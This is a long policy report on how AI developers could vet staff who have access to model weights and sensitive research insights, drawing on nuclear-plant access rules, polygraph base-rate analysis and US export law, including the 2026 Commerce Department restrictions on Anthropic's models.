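*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for baseline corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of weights. The developer reviews each position's level once a year and whenever its duties change significantly. Everyone fills out a disclosure form modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the person and their references. People are rescreened every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, so even those at the lowest level are rescreened twice as often as the nuclear critical group has criminal and credit checks.

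The draft describes the two ends of its scale more fully than the middle, so the match between its levels and the four tiers is approximate:

| Tier | Measures from RAND's levels | Nearest level in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary staff | ISL2: training, whistleblower protection, structured exit | SenL-1: disclosure form, standard nondisclosure agreement, periodic criminal checks |
| 2. See sensitive insights | ISL3: screening, spot checks, software that flags unusual activity | SenL-2 or SenL-3: the latter adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
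| 3. Change training or safeguards | ISL3, plus duty rotation and mandatory vacations from ISL4 | SenL-4: adds interviews, notice of travel, and agreement to two-person approval |
| 4. Move weights | ISL4, or ISL5 against the most capable states | SenL-5: adds intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving |

The draft's acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, but this doesn't commit either company to following it. Thiergart and colleagues consider the five levels the strongest substitute for government clearances that private companies can feasibly run, but doubt that they would be enough against a leading state. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a revised version of the draft's screening section, describes two routes: a formal partnership in which the government investigates people, or the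 five levels run by the company. It rates the partnership as giving the strongest assurance. The government has shown some interest. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed "assisting with personnel vetting" among the forms of help for willing AI companies.

### An illustrative developer with 4,000 employees

The work the tiers create depends on how many people are in each. Suppose a developer has 4,000 employees, of whom 200 can move weights. Suppose also that it rechecks tier 2 every five years, the interval for most nuclear workers, tier 3 every three years, the interval for the critical group, and tier 4 every year, close to the 13 months in the SL5 draft.

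The developer then changes its systems so that researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, which leaves 25 people who can move weights. The other 175 can still change how models are trained, so they move down to tier 3.

| Tier | People before | Rechecks a year before | People after | Rechecks a year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary staff | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
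| 2. See sensitive insights | 1,350 | 270 | 1,350 | 270 |
| 3. Change training or safeguards | 450 | 150 | 625 | 208 |
| 4. Move weights | 200 | 200 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 4,000 | 620 | 4,000 | 503 |

The number of rechecks falls by only 19%, because the 175 people who move to a lower tier still need one every three years. The time spent on rechecks falls much further, because the deepest checks take the longest. If a recheck takes two hours in tier 2, five in tier 3 and 20 in tier 4, the total drops from 5,290 hours a year to about 2,080.

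First-time investigations would also make up much of the program's work. If the developer fills a fifth of the jobs in tiers 2 to 4 with new people each year, it has to do 400 of these investigations annually. The change doesn't affect that total, but it reduces the number of people who need the deepest investigation from 40 to five.

Turnover also weakens the five-year recheck. If a fifth of tier 2 leaves every year, only about a third of the people hired in a given year will still be there when their recheck comes due. The 270 rechecks in the table are therefore an upper limit, and the developer would never recheck most of the researchers it hires. Nuclear intervals look too long for a company like this, at least in tier 2. Three years would be better, though only about half would still be there to be rechecked.

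The SL5 draft has the opposite problem. It would have the developer rescreen all 4,000 people at least every 18 months, or at least 2,667 rechecks a year, more than four times as many as in the table. About half would be for ordinary staff who can't reach anything sensitive. A developer facing the most capable states may have reason to do this because an attacker could use a recruiter or an office manager to get closer to a researcher. Most developers would probably do more good by putting the effort into the top two tiers.

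Monthly approvals are most sensitive to the size of the group. If the developer copies the 31-day list for tier 4 alone, managers would approve about 2,400 entries a year for a group of 200 people, or 300 for a group of 25. Putting everyone in tiers 2 to 4 on such a list would produce 24,000 entries a year. At five minutes each, these would take 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A company of this size could spare the time. The greater risk is that managers who see the same names every month will stop reading them.

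A small top tier improves security, apart from its effect on the workload. A foreign intelligence service that needs an insider to move the weights has 25 people to approach instead of 200, and the developer can get to know 25 people well.

But the group can be too small. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two authorized people present whenever anyone is in a protected area. Keeping a pair on duty around the clock at one site takes at least nine people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for vacations and illness. The 25 people could therefore cover two sites but not three. In a very small group, the same two people may also repeatedly approve each other's requests, which makes collusion easier.

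### Why insights are harder to sort

This method suits weights because they are files in places the developer can list. A developer can keep them on a few servers and off laptops, and its permission settings show who can read those servers. Every month, a manager can go through the list of people with direct access and ask whether each person's work would stop without it. Often it would not, because many people who study a model's behavior can do so without copying the weights.

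The same question is much harder to answer for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixes of data. With no restrictions, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who gives her a summary. At ISL3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. At ISL4, two people have to approve it. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and her request goes through an administrator who isn't cleared to see the technical content.

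Chen is never on the recipe's access list in the restricted versions, but she still gets her answer because she knows what to ask and a summary is enough. Research often doesn't work this way. If the data and the recipe interact unexpectedly, someone has to see both, because the person writing the summary may not know which detail matters and Chen may not know to ask for it.

At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. RAND's team calls this "particularly challenging" for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Their evidence may still understate the disruption, because they drew on 20 experts, most of them in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The experts disagreed mainly about whether the protection was worth the disruption, and a panel with more researchers might well have been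 less willing to accept that disruption.

Using one boundary to protect both weights and insights can greatly increase the number of people who need SenL-5, the highest clearance. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires every system with network access to protected information to be inside a physically hardened area, which only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. Read literally, this rule would require a researcher who worked on that network but never touched the weights to have either SenL-5 clearance or a SenL-5 escort all day. The 25 custodians in the example above could not escort even a small part of the research staff, so the developer would have to raise hundreds of people to SenL-5. The revised screening section refers instead to unescorted access to the systems that hold the weights, which would keep the SenL-5 group much smaller.

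A developer would do better to keep separate boundaries for weights and insights. RAND's researchers accept that a company might reasonably aim for a high level of protection for its weights and a lower one for its insights. For weights, the developer can keep a short list of people whose access is approved monthly. For insights, it could authorize a researcher once for tier 2 and then keep a list for each sensitive project, which the project's lead would review when the work changes or every few months. The lists should also shrink as insights age. Some insights stay valuable for years, but others lose their value within weeks as competitors discover them, and there is little point in vetting people to see something already public.

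The few people who combine insights across projects should be vetted for what they know, not only for what they can access. A research lead who plans the next model may know more of the company's secrets than anyone else, and could take them without copying a file. That lead should be vetted at tier 3 or 4, even with no access to weights or training systems. The developer should also count what people learned on earlier projects, since a researcher who has worked on five sensitive projects still remembers all five after losing access to four.

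## Checking people before they get access

Once a developer knows which jobs need authorization, it has to decide what to find out about applicants. Nuclear plants use a fixed list of checks, which suits operators, guards and traveling maintenance crews better than AI researchers. An imaginary candidate for a tier 2 job, which would let him see sensitive insights, is 29 and grew up in Brazil. Over the past three years he spent 14 months finishing a doctorate in Zurich, 16 months at a lab in London and six months at a startup in San Francisco, which pays him very well.

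The developer would want to know whether a person given access is unreliable, meaning dishonest, careless or unstable enough to do harm on their own. It would also want to know whether a foreign state or a rival company has recruited them with money, threats or an appeal to their convictions. Most of the nuclear checks look for the firings, debts and arrests that unreliable people often have in their past. A recruited person may have none of these, and has good reason to be punctual, sober and well liked.

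### Identity

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear plant must confirm that an applicant's Social Security number belongs to the applicant. For foreign nationals, it must also confirm their immigration status. It then compares the claimed identity with the results of the fingerprint check, if it has them.

These steps were weaker in practice than they sound. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010) found that plants confirmed Social Security numbers indirectly, through the employment, credit and reference checks. The government's E-Verify system could have helped, but immigration officials told the auditors that the law limited it to confirming a new hire's right to work in the United States.

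Of the nuclear checks, verifying identity still carries over best to AI developers. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities apply for jobs there, and a remote employee may never meet a colleague. Before giving a new employee or contractor a laptop, the developer should have someone examine their passport in person and confirm that they are the person who did the interviews.

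The NRC's 2026 proposal would drop some of the specific identity requirements from the rule and keep some of the approved methods in guidance, partly because plants would still report access information to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which keeps the terrorist watch list. The government would have to set up a similar arrangement for AI developers, so the stricter current rule is the better model for now. Neither version would catch an applicant who uses their real name but secretly works for someone else.

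### Employment history and references

For a first-time applicant, a plant looks back three years. It must question every employer from the most recent year. For the two years before that, it questions whichever employer the applicant worked for longest in each calendar month. It asks why the applicant left and whether the employer would rehire them, and it finds out what they did while unemployed. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant records this and looks for another source.

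NRC and industry staff told the NRC's Office of the Inspector General that former employers often confirm the dates of a job but refuse to discuss performance, for fear of a lawsuit. The plant may then turn to a co-worker or another reference, or accept a pay stub or tax form, which shows that someone held the job but not how they behaved in it.

The candidate's London employer might well give only his dates of employment. For his time in Zurich, the rule would require the plant to verify that he registered for classes and received grades showing that he took part. A doctoral student in his last year may have neither, so a developer would do better to call his supervisor. The developer can also compare his résumé with his papers, talks and public code, which show where he worked and with whom. This is a good way to catch an invented career, but it reveals little about years of unpublished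 work inside a company.

Three years of history is too little for the most sensitive jobs. In *Control & Computer Security*, Kelly (2025), a retired FBI agent, says that US government investigators handling security clearances sometimes go back to a person's eighteenth birthday and talk to neighbors. He adds that it is convenient when a new hire has never left the country. Our candidate has lived in four countries, and a developer can't send someone to interview neighbors in all of them. For tiers 3 and 4, the developer could at least ask for ten years of history and verify the main jobs and degrees.

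References have similar limits. Even if the rules exclude relatives and housemates, applicants tend to suggest people who like them. In a small research field, a reference may also work for a competitor and have reasons to praise or disparage the applicant. The developer can reduce this bias by asking each reference to name someone else who knows the applicant.

The reference check should also cover habits that matter in an AI lab, such as whether the applicant kept colleagues' unpublished results to himself, shared passwords, or copied work files to his own computer because it was easier. A former colleague might know the answers, which are more relevant to the job than a general statement of good character. But the colleague would probably not know if an official from a foreign consulate had been taking the applicant to dinner.

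### Credit and criminal records

Plants must review an applicant's full credit history and look for misuse of Social Security numbers. If the applicant has lived abroad and has less than seven years of U.S. credit history, the plant must document its attempts to get information from the other countries, but those attempts don't have to succeed.

A candidate who has been in the United States for six months might have an American credit file with little in it besides a credit card, so it would look clean. Even a full file mostly lists what a person owes, so money from a foreign intelligence service might not appear in it. A private loan from a relative's business partner would not appear either.

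Debt makes some people easier to bribe, but a well-paid researcher may care more about status or the chance to run something. A Beijing startup had offered Linwei Ding a senior title and stock, and nothing in the public account of his case suggests that debt drove him to take Google's files. For tiers 3 and 4, a short disclosure of outside income, company shares and foreign loans would be more relevant than a credit score. The disclosure relies on the candidate's honesty, but the developer would have a clear reason to act if it discovered a lie.

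For the criminal check, the plant sends fingerprints to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI. The reviewing official must then consider the entire record. AI developers don't have this channel and would usually have to search court records by name, which can mix up people with similar names or miss a conviction in another state. The candidate would need to obtain police certificates from Brazil, Switzerland and the United Kingdom himself.

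The criminal record check is cheap and can turn up fraud or theft, so a developer should keep it for everyone in tiers 2 to 4. The developer shouldn't expect it to find much, because few researchers are likely to have serious convictions and an intelligence service can choose a recruit who has none.

Foreign records also take time, which conflicts with the nuclear rule that information is good for only 30 days. The candidate's references could expire before the last police certificate arrives. A developer should allow a longer period and repeat only the quick checks at the end. It could also let the candidate start on ordinary work in tier 1 in the meantime. The NRC would give new plants similar flexibility by letting them postpone the full access program until just before they first load fuel into the reactor. It reasons that unused fuel doesn't become more dangerous by arriving on site.

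### The psychological assessment

In the psychological assessment, the clinician looks for personality disturbances or mental illness that could make someone untrustworthy or unreliable. If a medical condition might be relevant, the clinician consults medical staff before the reviewing official receives the evaluation and a recommendation.

The assessment might identify a candidate whose paranoia or instability would be dangerous in a job with a lot of power. It would be less useful for finding divided loyalties. Someone can be in good mental health and still believe that AI models should belong to everyone, or want to start a company with their employer's secrets. A threat against a candidate's sister in another country wouldn't necessarily change the candidate's scores either.

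The regulation specifies who may conduct the assessment and which ethical principles apply, but it sets no minimum for how well the test must predict misconduct. A developer that adopted a test and a threshold without evidence of how well they predict misconduct wouldn't know how many good researchers it was rejecting, or whether it was rejecting anyone dangerous.

The assessment also creates the most personal document in the file, and employment law limits when a company can ask someone to take it. For most people in tier 2, the benefit is probably too small to justify the assessment. The case for requiring it is stronger in tier 3, where one vengeful or badly disturbed person might sabotage a model's safeguards, and for the few people in tier 4.

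Even for these jobs, the developer might learn more from an hour with an experienced security interviewer. Unlike the clinical interview, this one would be about whether an outsider could recruit the candidate. The interviewer could ask who might want something from him, whether anyone could put pressure on his family, and what he would do if a stranger offered him money for a file.

### Drugs, alcohol and fatigue

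Under the fitness-for-duty rules in Part 26, plants test workers for drugs and alcohol before and after granting access. At newer plants licensed under Part 53, the Code of Federal Regulations allows at most 14 days between the first test and the start of access. Plants now aim for a random testing rate of 50% a year. The NRC would lower the rate to 25% for most of the plants' own employees but keep it at 50% for contractors and the most critical jobs.

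The NRC has about 35 years of results to support this change. Contractors have tested positive two to three times as often as plants' own employees. Each year, detected attempts to cheat on laboratory tests, usually with synthetic urine or another substitute, make up 25% to 30% of drug-testing violations. Saliva tests should help because the collector can watch the person give the sample.

All this makes sense in a control room, where an accident can begin within minutes of an impaired operator's mistake. But an insider who copies secrets does it deliberately, can choose the time, and is more dangerous sober and well rested than intoxicated. Ding uploaded files for about a year, and a negative drug test during that time would have revealed nothing about the uploads. A drug habit could expose an employee to debt or blackmail, but a positive result is weak evidence of either. The nuclear tests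 also cover marijuana, which adults can legally use in California.

Part 26 also restricts working hours. Applying those limits to a whole research staff would greatly reduce a developer's flexibility, and most of the mistakes it prevented would be harmless.

There are some exceptions. A few people at a developer could cause lasting harm with one mistake before anyone else had a chance to correct it:

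- An engineer on call at night could change the wrong permission and expose the weights to the internet.
- Someone who approves transfers or releases could wave through a copy of the wrong model.
- A tired security analyst could dismiss the alert that shows files leaving the network. This job resembles that of an alarm station operator at a plant.
- A person supervising a live test of AI agents might fail to stop them before they damage an outside system.

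Another NRC proposal, covering microreactors (reactors much smaller than those at ordinary plants), contains a useful way to find such jobs. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a microreactor's owner could design its own fitness-for-duty program if no credible mistake by an operator or maintenance worker could expose someone to more than 1 rem of radiation in an accident. The owner could also do so if the reactor would stay within that limit without any action by operators.

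A developer could ask whether a plausible mistake in a given job would do irreversible harm. It may not if a second person must confirm every transfer of weights, or if the system delays each transfer long enough for someone to cancel it. For jobs where a mistake could still do irreversible harm, limits on consecutive hours and an easy way to hand over a shift seem more useful than random drug tests. If a supervisor suspects that someone is impaired, a video call may not be enough. The NRC's proposals would allow many remote assessments but would still require a trained person to be present to assess immediate impairment, partly because an assessor can't smell alcohol over video.

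### Why a good test still accuses mostly innocent people

A developer worried about recruitment would like a test for disloyalty, which, unlike drug use, leaves nothing chemical to measure. The polygraph, the best-known attempt at such a test, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The access rule doesn't require nuclear plants to use it, and US law bars most private employers from using it in hiring. But it has prompted an unusually clear analysis of what any screening test can do.

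In 1999 Congress required polygraph tests for people with access to sensitive information at the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The testing program grew from about 800 employees to 13,000 and then about 20,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Some laboratory staff kept objecting, and in 2001 Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence. The result was the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The council is separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has the same initials.

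The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It gave the test an accuracy of 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was more than the research supported. An examiner can still choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails. The council worked out the results for a sensitive threshold, meant to catch most spies, and for a strict one, meant to spare loyal employees:

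| Result | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. The strict threshold would reduce that to 41 people, but eight spies would pass. The strict test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but simply passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

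The trouble comes from the base rate, which is how common spies are among the people tested. Before the test, the odds that a person is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. A failed test multiplies those odds by the share of spies who fail divided by the share of loyal people who fail. At the sensitive threshold this is 80% divided by 16%, or 5, so the odds rise to 5 to 999, which is about 1 in 200. The strict threshold multiplies the odds by about 51, so a failure is much stronger evidence of spying, but few spies fail.

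The illustrative developer with 4,000 employees has to investigate 400 new people a year for tiers 2 to 4. If one candidate in 1,000 is working for someone else, then at these rates the sensitive test would flag 64 loyal people a year and catch a recruited one about every three years. The strict test would flag one or two loyal people a year and catch a recruited one about every 12 years.

Nobody knows what share of candidates for jobs at AI developers are spies. A foreign state that badly wanted a model might push that share well above one in 1,000 for the most sensitive jobs. But even if one candidate in 100 were a spy, only about one in 21 of those who failed the sensitive test would be one.

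The same arithmetic applies to a credit problem, a personality score or a suspicious gap in a résumé. The usefulness of a warning sign depends on how much more common it is among recruited people than among loyal ones. Suppose, for example, that 90% of recruited candidates have lived abroad or have close contacts there, but so do 70% of loyal ones. Among candidates with such ties, about one in 780 would then be recruited, compared with one in 1,000 overall. In a workforce this international, foreign ties are almost useless as a filter, although they may still help an interviewer decide what to ask.

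Combining several weak checks can help. If two warning signs are independent, their effects multiply, so one that raises the odds of recruitment fivefold and another that raises them tenfold would together raise them fiftyfold. The National Research Council thought there were good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of doing so for security screening. Our candidate's warning signs are not independent, because his thin credit file, unreachable former landlord and missing police record all result from his recent move. Counting them as three reasons for suspicion would penalize him three times for the same thing.

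Polygraphs would probably perform worse in practice than in the example. The council based its estimates on 57 studies, nearly all about specific incidents such as mock crimes, where the examiner knows what to ask. A screening question like "Did you ever reveal classified information?" is vaguer, and even an honest person may be unsure of the answer. There was also evidence that truthful members of stigmatized groups can react as liars do, which should worry a company with many foreign staff. Spies can also train to beat the test. IT World Canada reported that silently counting backward might be enough to change a person's responses.

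The council advised agencies that used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests this way because they can follow up with a more accurate one. Security officers have no more accurate test, so they can only ask more questions and examine more records, and they may never resolve the doubt.

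Under the nuclear standard, unresolved doubt keeps a person out. A developer that copied this standard and used a sensitive test would turn away dozens of good researchers a year. It should keep the strict standard for the people who can move model weights, who are few enough that it can investigate each doubtful case at length. In tier 2, a single weak warning sign should lead to a conversation and perhaps to narrower access at first.

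### Sharif Mobley and the limits of nuclear screening

The best-known embarrassment for nuclear screening is Sharif Mobley, an American al Qaeda suspect who had worked for contractors at six nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, he spent 76 weeks at the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants in New Jersey and 12 weeks at four others in Pennsylvania and Maryland. As a laborer, he carried supplies and helped with routine maintenance, mostly when plants shut down to refuel. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Qaeda suspect had worked at nuke plants in NJ and Pa* (2010), a union spokesman described his "red badge" clearance as the highest a laborer could get.

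Mobley then moved to Yemen. In early 2010 the authorities there detained him as a suspected member of al Qaeda and accused him of shooting a guard dead while trying to escape from a hospital. They later dropped the terrorism allegations but charged him with the killing. Nobody accused him of trying to attack a nuclear plant, as ABC7 Chicago's *Al-Qaida suspect from NJ worked at 6 nuke plants* noted at the time.

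Mobley met the federal background requirements as recently as 2008, according to a company statement reproduced in Three Mile Island Alert's *Security*. Whether the checks failed depends on what there was to find, and when. After talking to the plants, NRC managers said there was no evidence that he had become radical before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. If he hadn't, the earlier investigations had nothing to find. But an unnamed law enforcement official said the US government had known of possible extremist ties before his arrest, according to Fox News' *Al Qaeda Suspect Worked at 5 U.S. Nuclear Plants*. The official didn't say how long before, but if Mobley still worked at the plants then, somebody should have warned them.

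Mobley's co-workers knew more about him than the investigators did. An industry investigation after the arrest found that he had told colleagues at a plant that "if a Holy War comes, look out." People had also seen unusual websites on his personal computer, including one with a picture of a mushroom cloud. One employee who had known him since 2002 was aware of all this, but it came out only during the investigation. His religious opinions were no reason to report him, but a remark that sounded like a threat to colleagues was. NRC inspectors told the auditors that behavioral observation training was essentially about spotting substance abuse.

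The auditors also noted that the personal history questionnaire didn't ask about foreign travel, and some interviewees suggested that it should. A developer would need to ask, since travel is one of the few subjects where the answers might bear on recruitment. Our candidate's list would be long and mostly routine. An interviewer would mainly use it to ask about trips that don't fit the rest of his life.

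In April 2002, Representative Edward Markey cited a senior security officer at Salem who said that plants were letting temporary workers into vital areas without complete background checks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for April 11, 2002* (2002) records the allegation without confirming or refuting it. Nine months later, the NRC issued its order tightening access authorization. Nothing connects the complaint to Mobley, who began working at Salem in 2002. Developers also bring in contractors at short notice, and may be tempted to let them start before the checks are done.

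We can't tell from public cases like these how often nuclear screening fails. Much of the inspector general's report is still secret, and no one can know which of the people turned away would have caused harm. Passing the checks also doesn't guarantee good conduct later, as the unsolved sabotage of a turbine at Belgium's Doel 4 reactor in 2014 suggests.

### Why it is still worth screening people

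Kelly recommends vetting people carefully and then assuming that the vetting failed. He points out that some employees are trustworthy when they join but change later, after a divorce, money trouble or disappointment with their employer. The better argument for screening is that it has benefits besides catching spies.

One argument for the polygraph is deterrence. The National Research Council rejected it as a way to detect spies but thought it might discourage violations, prompt confessions and put off risky applicants. The evidence came from field reports and indirect research, so it is suggestive at best. The effect also depends on people believing that the test works. AI researchers are unusually likely to understand base rates, and a foreign intelligence service certainly would, so a developer shouldn't rely on a bluff. Ordinary checks deter people without bluffing, because an applicant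 with an invented degree has good reason to fear a call to the university.

Checks also slow attackers down. A state that can place someone with a false name and a fake résumé in a remote job may need only a few weeks. If identity and employment checks prevent this, the state has to recruit a real researcher who can pass them. Kelly describes such recruitment as skilled work that takes a long time. The delay gives the developer more chances to notice, and a researcher who is approached may report it to the security team.

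Information from screening can also help later. Suppose Google had required Ding to declare any outside companies and to update the declaration when something changed. Failing to declare Zhisuan, the company he founded in 2023, would have been a violation in itself. The investigator who questioned him that December could also have checked his declaration instead of relying on his assurance that he wasn't planning to leave. To get this benefit, a developer has to ask about facts it could check later, such as outside jobs, shareholdings and regular travel.

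Managers may trust the result too much. The council warned that confidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other defenses, and that fear of a false accusation could drive skilled people away. An AI developer could also relax its defenses after a thorough background check, especially an expensive one. If it gave researchers broader access to weights because they had passed, each screening mistake would do more harm. The candidate from Zurich should get only the access his project needs, even if the check finds nothing against him.

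## Vetting foreign nationals within employment and export law

A nuclear plant could give unescorted access to a candidate from Zurich who has a Brazilian passport and a temporary work visa. The access rule excludes no nationality, though it requires extra checks on his immigration status and foreign credit history.

The NRC's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026), a notice issued in February, explains how a plant should validate a foreign worker's status. The plant must consult reliable independent sources in addition to the information the applicant supplies. One option is SAVE, a federal immigration database that is free to plants and usually returns a result within minutes. If SAVE shows temporary permission to work, the plant need not examine what kind of work the visa allows. A plant can also have a qualified specialist judge whether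 the documents are authentic, and in urgent cases it can bring the person in with an escort.

The notice followed failures in controlling access. In 2002 the NRC learned that someone had obtained access to a reactor's vital areas with a fraudulent Social Security number and an alien registration card. In October 2017 federal investigators identified several foreign nationals who had access without the right status to work at a plant. According to its *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026), the NRC asked for comments on a first draft in March 2020 and finished the notice almost six years later, partly because the industry wanted alternatives to government databases. In its *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter*, sent in September 2025, the agency agreed to revise the draft.

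A developer can make roughly the same check by examining passports and, after hiring someone, using E-Verify. It is harder to determine what else the developer may ask, such as whom the person knows abroad, and whether it may ask such questions only of foreign nationals.

### How much of the workforce comes from abroad

No frontier developer publishes the nationalities of its staff. The best available figures, collected in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, cover AI researchers in general. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier.

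Neither figure is a measure of foreign nationals, since a researcher with a degree from Beijing may have been an American citizen for ten years. But the figures do show that a foreign background is so common that it gives a security team little information. The illustrative developer with 4,000 employees has 2,000 people in tiers 2 to 4. If 70% of them were foreign-born or foreign-educated, a rule that treated this as a warning sign would flag 1,400 people.

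### When showing someone a file counts as an export

Export law is the main reason a developer may have to ask about nationality. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a license only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, as BIS explains in its answers to common questions. The Brazilian candidate could therefore read a controlled document without a license if the company could send it to Brazil without one.

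These requirements do not apply to naturalized citizens, US permanent residents, or the "protected individuals" that BIS exempts, such as refugees and people granted asylum. A developer that screened everyone born abroad would therefore be screening many people whom export law treats the same as native-born Americans.

The State Department's rules on arms exports, known as ITAR, cover technical data about weapons and other defense articles. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they count every country where a foreign person holds or has held citizenship or has permanent residency. An engineer who was born in China and became Canadian would be Canadian under the Commerce rules but both Chinese and Canadian under ITAR.

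Model weights have no export classification of their own. The Biden administration created one for certain advanced models in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. BIS removed it on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer therefore usually needs no license just to let a foreign employee work with weights.

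Just Security argues that some model outputs could themselves be controlled technology, especially during tests of whether an unreleased model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A foreign tester might see information that her employer could not legally have emailed to her. In most industries, a company can decide in advance who may see a controlled file because the file already exists, but a model may not generate the controlled information until the tester asks her question.

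Companies with controlled technology usually manage access through a technology control plan. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. The University of Pittsburgh's plans also list each participant's nationality and include security measures that apply after a project ends. An AI developer could build such a plan on the project access lists it already needs. As Just Security points out, the developer would also have to log prompts to internal models and the models' responses, because a record of opened files would not include the information the models generate.

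If an employee needs a license, the developer must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Each application covers one person. Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and ITAR's policy is to deny licenses for them. Just Security suggests excluding those employees from tests designed to produce weapons information, which is a much narrower restriction than excluding them from the model.

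Export control in the nuclear industry depends partly on vetting. The Department of Energy's export rules for civil nuclear technology, 10 CFR Part 810, generally let a US employer share that technology with a foreign employee who has unescorted access at an NRC-licensed facility and has signed a confidentiality agreement. A similar provision for AI would give developers a strong reason to vet people well. Commerce would first need a way to verify that a developer's vetting was sound.

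### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, as PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reported. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

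Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Nothing in the public account suggests that officials suspected an employee. Foreign staff lost access because export law groups them with foreign customers.

A second letter, on June 26, let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with approved organizations and their foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. The license requirement had therefore covered foreign employees' use of Mythos for two weeks and of Fable for 18 days.

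The letter's legal basis was disputed from the start. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely was not an export if the person received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's treatment of remote access as novel and notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power to control such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The head of BIS later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

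Commerce could send another developer a similar letter. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, but that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that June. A developer should therefore be able to cut off a defined group of employees from one model within hours while everyone else keeps working. This requires an accurate record of who counts as a foreign person under export law. The developer's export compliance staff should keep this record, away from the managers who decide whom to hire.

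### What an employer may ask

A nuclear plant runs its checks because a federal rule requires them, and many employment laws make exceptions for checks that the law requires. An AI developer that sets up its own program gets fewer of these exceptions. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where state law adds further limits:

| Check | Nuclear plant | AI developer in California |
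|---|---|---|
| Criminal record | Required before access | Allowed after a conditional job offer |
| Credit report | Required before access | Allowed only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Psychological test for mental illness | Required before access | Allowed after a conditional offer, if it is job-related and everyone entering the job takes it |
| Polygraph | Not part of the access rule | Employer may not require it |
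| Immigration status | Plant must validate it | Employer must confirm the right to work, and may need nationality for export control |

**Reports from screening firms.** The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report, whether or not the report covers credit. The employer must get the applicant's written permission and give written notice in a separate document, so a developer could not include the notice in a nondisclosure agreement. The consent form that nuclear applicants sign serves a similar purpose. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights, so that they can dispute mistakes.

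California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs, with an exception for jobs that involve access to trade secrets. The exception would cover nearly everyone in tiers 2 to 4, because people are placed in those tiers for their access to valuable secrets. It would not cover most recruiters or salespeople in tier 1. A developer could therefore run credit checks on the people it most wants to vet, although these checks are among the less useful parts of nuclear vetting.

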